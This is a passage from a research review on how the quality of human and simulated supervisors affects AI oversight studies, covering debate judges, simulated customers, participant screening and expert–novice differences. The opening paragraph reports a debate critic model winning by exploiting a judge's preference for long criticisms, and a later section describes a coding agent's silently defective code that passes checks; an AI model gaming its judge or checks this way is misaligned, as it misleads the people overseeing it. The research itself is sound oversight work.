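The researchers also varied the quality of the judge. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round in which the proposer answered the critic made up for this. This is useful evidence about robustness to worse AI judges, but less useful for human judges, because training teaches models to exploit the weak points of whoever gives the reward. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, since this particular judge favoured long criticisms, and the researchers had to impose a limit of at most 150 words. People have their own biases, which a limit chosen to protect Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite might not address.

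### A model's scores with human noise added

A language model can also supply the preferences of a simulated person while a formula supplies the mistakes. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this to test an interface for people who compare chatbot answers. The interface breaks each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers. A language model scored the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and the simulated annotators then chose between the texts by the Boltzmann rule, with β running from 0 to 10. On 50 pairs of answers, annotators who used the broken-down claims generally agreed more often with the dataset's human labels. The benefit was clearest when β was below 2.

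How the scores enter the formula may explain some of this. An annotator gives each answer a single score without the interface, but scores each claim separately with it. Shi and colleagues describe the result as an average of the claim scores, but their formulas add them up. If the simulation did the same, the interface would have made annotators more reliable simply because adding scores widens the gap between answers, even if it taught the annotators nothing new. Suppose two answers have ten claims each, with every claim worth 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. At β = 2, an annotator picks the better answer 55% of the time when single scores differ by 0.1, and 88% of the time when ten such differences are added up.

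Shi and colleagues also had 160 people use both the new interface and an ordinary one. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary interface and 66.3% with the new one, which took 18 seconds longer per comparison. The improvement grew to 6.4 points when they left out answers given with full confidence, which they take as support for the simulated result at low β. However, β measures how erratically someone chooses, and people can feel unsure while choosing consistently or feel certain while choosing badly. To test the simulation's prediction, they would have to measure each person's consistency, for example by asking the same question twice.

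## Language models in place of human users

Someone who asks an AI agent to change a flight or build a website is its supervisor, and often the only one. They have to explain the task, answer the agent's questions, notice mistakes and decide whether to accept the work, whereas a debate judge only has to choose between two answers. Many tests of agents now use a language model to play the user too.

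A popular test is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A model plays the customer, based on a short brief. In one brief used in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the right keyboard is out of stock, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The model writes to the agent and answers its replies until the conversation ends. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the expected state. The model can also fill in a survey about how the conversation went.

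Some simulated users don't have to notice their own mistakes. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, an assistant watches someone cook and gives advice. A control program has the simulated cook make a mistake, such as skipping a step, and privately tells the model playing the cook that this is a test. The model then judges whether the assistant has identified the mistake. This works as a test of the assistant, but it doesn't simulate a cook who doesn't realise that anything is wrong.

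### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of people covered every task, and GPT-5.2 was always the agent. Their User-Sim Index summarises the comparison as a score from 0 to 100:

Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

Style, information, clarification and reaction to errors all depend on how often certain behaviours occur. If a behaviour has rate M in the simulator and H in people, it scores

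100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

In one example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. To score outcomes, the researchers group tasks by difficulty, average the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, and subtract that average from 100. The ratings measure compares the survey answers.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcome gap (points) | Ratings | Index |
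|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 12.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

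The top row compares the groups of people with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, well short of the human score.

The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. When the agent caused problems, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, while simulators politely offered another email address. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents, which is plausible, although the comparison doesn't show which of the simulators' habits makes the tasks easier.

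The index gives politeness and message length as much weight as the agent's success rate. GPT-4o had one of the worst style scores, yet its outcome gap was nearly as small as the gap between groups of people. A researcher who only wants to measure an agent's success rate might therefore prefer GPT-4o to simulators with a higher index.

The survey answers matter more for supervision than style does. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more favourably than people did, scoring how human it seemed higher by 55% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. Either they missed the agent's errors, which would be a failure of supervision, or the check rejected acceptable solutions. Later audits did find faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. The participants were also role-playing,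 and someone who really had to catch the flight might check the booking more carefully.

### Why one study finds simulators too easy and another finds them too hard

Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. They report that simulated customers underestimate the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. Much of the apparent conflict with the "easy mode" finding comes from how they defined difficulty.

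They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. On the tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. But a simulated success rate of 0% can only be wrong by being too low. Chance also contributes to the gap. If the agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time with either kind of customer, it will still fail all five simulated runs about one time in six. The task then counts as one of the hardest, and the agent appears to do 30 points better with people.

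On tasks where the agent's success rate with simulated users was 60%, its success rate with American participants was 39.0%. This gap is harder to explain away, though it is based on three tasks.

Averaged over all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. In both studies, simulated customers were easier for the agent than real people on average. This gap is smaller than the largest ones in the larger study, which used a different agent, many more simulators and additional airline tasks.

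The average also hides a large difference between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), but that age group included only 22 speakers of the vernacular. Because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, dialect alone may not explain the difference.

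Even for the first group, the averages match partly because errors cancel out. The average gap across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of the vernacular. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 18.9 for vernacular speakers, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

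Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but for only 40% of those in simulation. This is a serious weakness for studying robustness to supervisor quality, because the simulator leaves out many of the mistakes such a study needs to examine.

### How much the score depends on the simulator

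The cooking results from *Interactive Visual Gym* mentioned earlier, where the same assistant's success fell from 28.9% to 2.2% when a different model played the cook, look less extreme without the deadline:

| Simulated cook | Success in time | Success at any time | Words per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
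| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

Qwen talked far more than the others. It finished about half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rarely on time. The researchers suspect that smaller models struggle to follow the long instructions for playing a user. If so, the 2.2% is weak evidence of how the assistant would do with an unskilled person.

The choice among capable models for the simulated customer can also change an agent's measured success rate by about nine percentage points, as much as many claimed improvements in agents. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

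Changing the prompt can also change how closely a simulated user matches real ones. When told to be less polite, the simulated customer matched Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of the vernacular more closely, but Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English less closely. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the match with Indian participants, but the equivalent change for Kenya worsened the match with Kenyan participants. Each difficulty level had only five runs per task, so some of these shifts may be noise.

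Agents can also adapt to a particular simulator during training. *Interactive Visual Gym* describes a small assistant trained with Gemini 3.7 Flash playing a novice cook. The assistant's success on held-out scenarios rose by 8.9 points when the same model played the cook, but by only 3.3 when the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Results varied by several points between runs, so the difference is only weak evidence that part of the gain was specific to the simulator.

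### Realistic conversation and bad supervision

A simulated user could sound human and still approve anything. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether published measures of realism would detect this problem. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games and documents, and had a simulated user replay each one with a new agent. They then introduced ten faults, for example by telling the simulated user to approve broken work, favour one agent or forget some of the requirements.

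The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six each. On the best measure from VISTA, one of those three sets, groups of simulated users who approved broken work almost always scored higher than groups of normal simulated users. Ending conversations too early could also make the simulator look more realistic. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users do, so shorter conversations brought some of its statistics closer to theirs.

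Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults. But they chose the faults themselves and counted a fault as detected if any one of several measures caught it, which favours larger sets of measures. The User-Sim Index was also first tested on customer-service tasks, which are very different from building apps. Even so, the result is a good reason to test directly whether a simulated user rejects bad work, instead of inferring this from how realistic its conversation is.

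### When people trust an uncertain answer

In a study called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) later gave the same questions to language models and compared the results with 15 published rates of human reliance, covering five subjects and three levels of confidence.

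People relied on confident answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on the least confident ones 6% to 15% of the time. Mistral Small, the most accurate of four models in the more controlled test, matched people fairly well on the least confident answers but relied on confident ones only 33% to 53% of the time. Its average error was 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for predicting the overall human average in every case and an expected difference of about 2.5 for a repeat of the human study.

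Other models failed in the opposite direction. Phi-3.5-mini relied on the least confident answers at least 66% of the time in every subject. Describing different kinds of user in the prompt cut its average error from 37.8 points to 20.0, but increased its errors about differences between subjects.

The models were better at ordering the conditions than at predicting the rates. Qwen2.5-72B had an average error of 30.9 points, yet its rank correlation with people was 0.87. It could help a researcher guess which wording people will trust more, but not how many will trust it. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model, so current frontier models may do better. Wang and Hu also had to reconstruct which wording went with each question, because the original study did not release that information.

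### Simulated experts and novices

A prompt can give a simulated user a level of expertise, which seems well suited to studying supervisor quality. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) wrote 32 personas (8 experts, 17 intermediates and 7 novices), each with a job, an age and a personality profile. The personas talked to a chatbot about 15 tasks, scoring every reply and noting problems in a diary. In one example, a technology executive scored a troubleshooting guide 0.4 out of 1 because it ignored the error code he had supplied, while a student gave the same guide 0.8 because it was easy to follow.

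That example is much more dramatic than the averages. In the main comparison, experts gave an average score of 0.807 and novices 0.837. The identity of the persona explained at most 1% of the variation in scores, and when the same personas repeated a task, their new scores were essentially unrelated to their earlier ones. The experts did find problems in 114 categories, compared with 60 for the novices. But the difference in scores between experts and novices also depended on the model behind the personas. On a subset of three tasks, it almost disappeared when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6.

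The researchers also collected 86 conversations from 43 people. Human and simulated scores for the same task differed by 0.188 on average, while two people's scores differed by 0.201. This test is easy to pass, because a program that gave every task its average human score would also differ from individual people by less than they differ from each other.

Participants then read three diaries for their task, by an expert, an intermediate and a novice persona, and rated how well each matched their own experience. The average rating was 3.07 out of 5. In 41% of cases they said the AI had found problems they had missed, and in 19% they said they had found problems the AI had missed. Jung and Na don't give separate ratings for each level of expertise, so the result doesn't show whether real novices recognised themselves in the novice diary. Only six of the 43 participants called themselves experts.

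*Interactive Visual Gym* compares its personas with 45 people who used the cooking simulator. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the simulated differences between low-trust and high-trust users scored 0.77 for following suggestions and 0.88 for disagreeing with the assistant. The difference in task success between skill levels scored only 0.56. It may be easier for a language model to act sceptical than to act unskilled, since acting unskilled requires making the same mistakes an unskilled person would.

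### The case for simulated users, and attempts to improve them

Simulated users are cheap and can cover far more cases than people can. Jung and Na paid $229 for 960 conversations, about 24 cents each. They found that larger panels kept revealing new problems after the average score had settled. Nobody checked that all of these problems were real, but a developer could use them as a list of possible faults to check. The cooking simulator can also make every assistant face the same mistake at the same point in a recipe, which would be hard to arrange with people.

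Language models are less repeatable than scripts because they won't necessarily behave the same way twice, but the average of many conversations is repeatable. Individual scores in Jung and Na's study were unpredictable, yet the average of all 32 personas changed by only 0.03 when a task was repeated.

Telling a model how people behave has not worked well so far. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

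Human data seems more promising, though the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like people. All four scored below Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size. The agent's success rate also fell below the human baseline with each of the four, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to trouble following the brief. None of the four had trained on these customers' conversations, because Zhou and colleagues kept those for testing.

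Better results have come from basing a simulated user on a particular person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues extract a profile from each real session, including the user's requirements, preferences and reasons for stopping. When they compared six simulators on 351 sessions, theirs was the most faithful to real users, both individually and as a group, but a simulator from earlier work was better at ranking the agents.

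The clearest evidence for training on human behaviour comes from the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, which involved no conversation. Customer-service simulators still need an equivalent test that trains them on one set of conversations and checks the result with different people.

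## How many people take part, and who they are

Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF on a real robot arm with one expert user, while Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge debates. A claim that a method is robust to supervisor quality depends as much on how widely participants differ as on how many take part. How widely they differ depends on where researchers recruit, whom they exclude and how much they train the rest.

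### Where supervisors come from

The most convenient supervisor is a member of the research team. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, notes that in-house experts, often the researchers themselves, labelled training data in the field's early years. Some researchers still do this, including Kim and colleagues and, for two tasks, Christiano and colleagues. Researchers make unusually good supervisors because they know how the method learns and want it to work. For example, the designers of HIL-SERL know that long takeovers can make training unstable, so they will keep theirs short, whereas a stranger has to learn this from instructions.

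Students are nearly as convenient, since a robotics lab can easily get them to come in person. Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*. Among the studies that stated whether participants were students, 19% used only students. Students tend to be young, educated and comfortable with computers.

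Some student groups are much more selective. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had 19 people act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. As debaters, they also had to defend false answers, so they presumably knew the usual tricks for doing so when they judged. This is a good panel for finding out how well debate can work, but not how it works with ordinary judges.

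Studies that use contractors hire them through companies that specialise in labelling data. For *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They hired ten people through Surge AI, which also handled qualification, training and payment. Hiring this way favours people who pass the company's tests and do well enough to keep getting work.

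Online workers sign up for short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They are the easiest source of large and varied groups, but they choose which tasks to do, and researchers often accept only people with a long record of approved work. They are of little use for supervising a robot in a laboratory. Domain professionals, such as the radiologists in the study by Sun and colleagues, have knowledge that researchers would rarely find by screening the general public. These professionals are scarce and busy, which is one reason Alves and colleagues found so few public datasets of real expert decisions.

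### From one operator to 507 judges

The next table gives the number of supervisors in some of the main studies. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed existing data, including PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were.

| Study | Year | Job | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Dong and colleagues | 2023 | Taking over from a robot | 1 | Expert user |
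| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 2026 | Taking over from a robot | 8 | Experienced robot operators |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2026 | Redirecting a robot | 27 | Novices and experts |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2024 | Comparing robot clips | 5 | Students from unrelated subjects |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | 2026 | Rating harm | 100 | Annotators of an existing dataset |
| Bowman and colleagues | 2022 | Answering questions with a chatbot | 10 | Contractors |
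| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Judging debates | 19 | Mostly student debaters and researchers |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | Judging debates | 68 | Half sceptical of the consensus on COVID-19 |
| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Judging debates | 507 | About half with a false belief about the topic |

The oversight studies have grown a lot since 2022. The two recent ones also deliberately included worse supervisors by making sure that some judges started with mistaken beliefs. Robot studies remain small, and their comparisons of methods often involve fewer people than the table suggests. For example, Teegavarapu and colleagues studied how eight operators behaved, but only four people supervised the runs that ranked the methods.

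Samples of this size are normal in neighbouring fields. The most common sample size at CHI 2014 was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants. After removing extreme cases, Caine found a median of 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones, so the difference in numbers between robot operators and online judges is partly due to whether people have to attend in person. She warns that a sample size isn't appropriate just because many others have used it.

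### What papers leave out

Readers often can't tell who the supervisors were. McKee used a language model to check the papers from recent meetings of NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences, and found that about 9% had collected new data from people. The next table shows how many of those papers reported three basic facts.

| Fact reported | AAAI, 2021–2023 | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | Both conferences, weighted |
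|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 9.9% | 53.6% | 25.8% |
| Participants' consent | 2.6% | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| Pay | 19.5% | 33.6% | 24.6% |

A missing statement doesn't prove that the review or payment never happened. Researchers also disagree about whether paid labellers count as research participants, and the Association for Computational Linguistics lists the two separately in its checklist for authors. Pay matters beyond ethics because it affects who volunteers and how hard they try.

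Robotics has a similar problem. In *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?*, Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022) reviewed three years of papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Of 236 studies, 139 didn't report how they recruited participants, 118 omitted compensation, and 62 omitted gender. The 139 include papers that described their participants as university students without explaining how they recruited them, so some do give a rough idea of who took part.

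Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) found in *How WEIRD is CHI?* that 73% of study findings at CHI from 2016 to 2020 are based on samples from Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population. Only 39% of the papers gave detailed information about participants' countries. About a third described participants' education, and in those papers around 70% of participants had been to college.

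Nationality is only a rough guide to how someone will supervise. In the shopping tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent's success differed clearly between two groups of Americans but not between countries. A more international sample would be an improvement, but its supervisors wouldn't necessarily vary more in quality.

### Screening, training and exclusion

Researchers usually screen participants for quality before they collect any data. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this screening in unusual detail. Its participants acted as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to some harm. They weren't supervising an AI, but they came from the same pool of online workers that supervision studies use. The researchers admitted only fluent English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, between 100 and 1,000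 completed studies on Prolific, and an approval rate of 99% or more.

Participants then had to answer an arithmetic question and six questions about a legal concept correctly before they could start. They could try as often as they liked, but the researchers encouraged anyone who was struggling to leave. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, six ran out of time and 212 finished. The researchers rejected nine of the finishers for using AI despite a ban and excluded four who failed both attention checks, which left 199.

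The results leave out 36% of the people who opened the survey. The final exclusions removed only 13 people out of 212, or 6%, so readers would have underestimated the loss if the paper had reported only those. Some of the 94 may have had other things to do, but they probably include the people who couldn't follow the instructions. Losing those people is reasonable in a study of how jurors apply a legal concept they have understood, but researchers testing robustness to poor supervisors would most want to keep them.

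The approval rate is probably a weaker filter than it looks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined the Prolific records of 408 workers and found that researchers had approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions. With so few rejections, a worker can presumably reach a 99% approval rate without being especially careful.

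Researchers may also exclude the best supervisors. Bowman and colleagues gave five people specialised exam questions, and gave another five people questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. In each group, one person did far better than the others without any help, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both also beat the AI model's best result. The researchers excluded them because the experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which participants must know less than the model and experts who know more make the final check.

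This was a fair decision for the study's question. The remaining eight people beat the model by about 10 percentage points when they used it as an assistant, and improved on their unaided scores by up to 36 points. But the result applies only to people who do badly alone. A strong supervisor might gain little from the same assistant, or might accept its mistakes, and the analysis excludes the two people who could have provided some evidence on this.

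Training narrows the range of skill among participants by raising the lower end. Michael and colleagues wanted their judges to be as effective as possible, so they told them the correct answer after every debate, ranked them on a leaderboard and ran the project for about six months. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers introduced consultancy in June, four months after data collection began, when the judges had already had practice. If practice helps in both formats, the comparison may understate the advantage of debate.

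In a third of their mistakes, even these practised judges ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their final reasoning. Michael and colleagues think more training could fix this. Untrained judges may well do it more often, so 84% is a better estimate of what debate can achieve with practised judges than with new ones.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

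Excluding unreliable people can change the answer as well as reduce the noise. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one annotator gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency separately for each theme, such as self-harm:

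inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that person's ratings picked at random

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

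Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed 17 labels compared with panels drawn from all of them, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11. If the dataset contains about 150 requests, the published figure of 18.6% combines both comparisons, for a total of 28 reversed labels. Removing the less consistent half would then have reversed only about 11% of labels, which is still a large effect for a routine data-cleaning step.

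The more consistent half rated requests as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100, so removing the less consistent half makes a panel stricter as well as less noisy. It may also remove some good judges, because the measure can penalise careful distinctions. For example, someone who scores mild requests about self-harm lower than severe ones looks less consistent than someone who gives them all the top score. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering on this measure leads to better reward models.

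They also tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics and other traits, but these explained almost none of it. A researcher who wants both consistent and inconsistent annotators therefore can't get them by recruiting a demographic mix. Asking people some questions twice is a more direct way to identify them, and it takes little extra work in a labelling study.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

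Online participants may use AI to answer for them. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Sehgal and colleagues, to whom 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly gave their chat histories and Prolific records. These people had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over more than three years. Although 68% of them had used it on a study at least once, 21 people made 64% of the assisted submissions.

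The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the people who shared their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are probably more likely than other workers to use it on a study.

The rate also varies greatly between websites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They found signs of AI-written answers from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, but from more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, which is another reason to doubt that filter. The researchers relied on clues such as pasted text, so they couldn't confirm individual cases or tell whether a chatbot had written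 an answer or only polished it. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident AI involvement in up to 45% of one laboratory's submissions. One participant's answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound. Such figures come from particular tasks and websites, so the rate across Prolific as a whole could be much lower.

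When judges in a study of supervisors copy a chatbot's answers, how much this distorts the results depends on how much better the chatbot is than the judges. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, people chose the right statement about half the time before reading any arguments, while several commercial models were right about 85% of the time. If 1% of judges had copied a model's answer, the group's starting accuracy would have risen by about a third of a percentage point. If 80% had, it would have risen to 78%, most of the "human" answers would have come from a chatbot, and weak supervisors would have looked much like strong ones.

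Copying from a chatbot can be harder to spot in preference labelling, where there may be no correct answer to check against. In more than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT had answered a question about something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the chatbot's preferences, even though the labels were recorded as a person's.

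Current safeguards are weak. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-written text checks only open-ended answers. Nguyen and colleagues used that detector along with other checks and caught nine of the 212 people who finished their study, or 4%. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and Nguyen's took 48 minutes and paid $10. Robot studies hardly have this problem, since participants are usually in the laboratory operating the controls themselves.

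### The case for small pools

Robot time is the main reason so few people supervise robots. In the RAM-card task of Luo and colleagues, one training run took an hour and a half. If 20 operators each trained six methods once at that rate, the experiment would need 180 hours on the robot and nine hours from each operator. Labelling recorded clips is much quicker and doesn't use robot time.

Caine defends small studies on similar grounds. Some populations are small or hard to reach, such as astronauts and surgeons, and a laboratory with four prototypes and a week of access to participants can't test hundreds of people. She also argues that no fixed size makes a sample valid. Each extra participant adds information, but usually less than the one before. She advises researchers to report both the sample size that a statistical calculation recommends and the size they could manage, and to explain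 the difference. Small samples still have serious statistical limits, particularly for comparing methods.

Some conclusions need very few people. One expert was enough to show that RLIF can teach a real arm to fit a peg into a hole, because the claim was only that it could be done. A few people can also expose a fault that no script would have produced. The operators of the humanoid robot in *ROVE* hesitated when they took over, and HG-DAgger copied the hesitation. That problem is worth taking seriously without testing a hundred more operators.

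A claim of robustness is harder to support with a small pool, because it is about differences between people. Eight experienced operators may all be good at the same things. A laboratory that has time for only eight participants could learn more about robustness by recruiting four experienced operators and four people who have never used a 3D mouse, and by keeping the novices in the results even if they perform very badly.

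## How expert and novice supervisors differ

Researchers who compare expert and novice supervisors have to decide which kind of expertise they mean. A supervisor can be experienced with the task, the robot or AI model, the controls, or supervising itself. Someone with one of these kinds of experience may be a beginner at the others.

### Four kinds of expertise

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separated knowledge of the task from knowledge of the AI. Thirty-six people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the available checks but broke one of the requirements. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of these defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, the groups were small, and the beginners'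 17% was two defects out of twelve.

Supervising is a separate skill from doing the task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), subject experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which is thorough but saves no time. A skilled supervisor would know what to check, and some participants worked this out, concentrating on unusual answers and on tests with zero or full marks.

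This skill can also change quickly. The programmers in the coding study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Their Python skills can't have improved much in between, so they had probably become more suspicious or better at checking. Some of their alertness was short-lived. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between.

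Robot studies often use "experienced" to mean skilled with the controls. *I3L* (2026) tests a robot training method with three operators who differ in their experience of remote control. As the robot learned to hang up a mug, the cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The second operator intervened about twice as much as the others at the start, but the figures don't show whether that operator was less skilled with the controls or less patient.

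### Who counts as an expert

The simplest measure is to ask people about their experience, but the answer depends on the question. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, asked 40 students at the University of Waterloo four questions:

| Experience reported | Share of the students | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had interacted with a robot | 55% | 22 |
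| Familiar with robot programming | 40% | 16 |
| Had taken part in a human-robot study | 10% | 4 |
| Familiar with this model of robot | 5% | 2 |

The researchers called the 16 with programming experience "experts". The other definitions were also defensible, and would have given the study anywhere from two experts to 22. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies of people and robots and found that 61% gave no information about participants' expertise with computers or robots. The rest measured it in such different ways that they were hard to compare.

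Education and job titles are easier to verify than self-rated knowledge. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) counts people as experienced in entomology if they have at least a year of university courses in it. It also asks participants to rate their own knowledge, but warns that novices may overestimate how much they know and experts may underestimate it.

A good reputation is weak evidence of accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked 123 life scientists in six workshops to rate themselves and each other, and then to estimate facts from their own fields. Self-ratings correlated strongly with colleagues' ratings (0.85), and colleagues tended to rate people with more years of experience higher. But the ratings did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. Reputation may still be slightly informative, because the more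 highly rated scientists were at least slightly more accurate in five of the six workshops after a group discussion. The test was also too short to measure anyone's accuracy well, with only five to ten questions per workshop.

A researcher can instead infer expertise from how someone performs, for example by fitting β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule, to their choices. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) warns that such methods often assume all experts do a task the same way, and so may label people with a different strategy as novices. A robot operator who prefers to grasp an object from the other side could easily be mislabeled this way.

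Supervisors' skill also needs to be measured on different cases from those used to measure how much AI helps them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI help. When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, with each extra point of error without AI associated with 0.36 points more improvement. This was misleading because the benefit is the error without AI minus the error with it, so a radiologist who was unlucky without AI looked both less skilled and more improved. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

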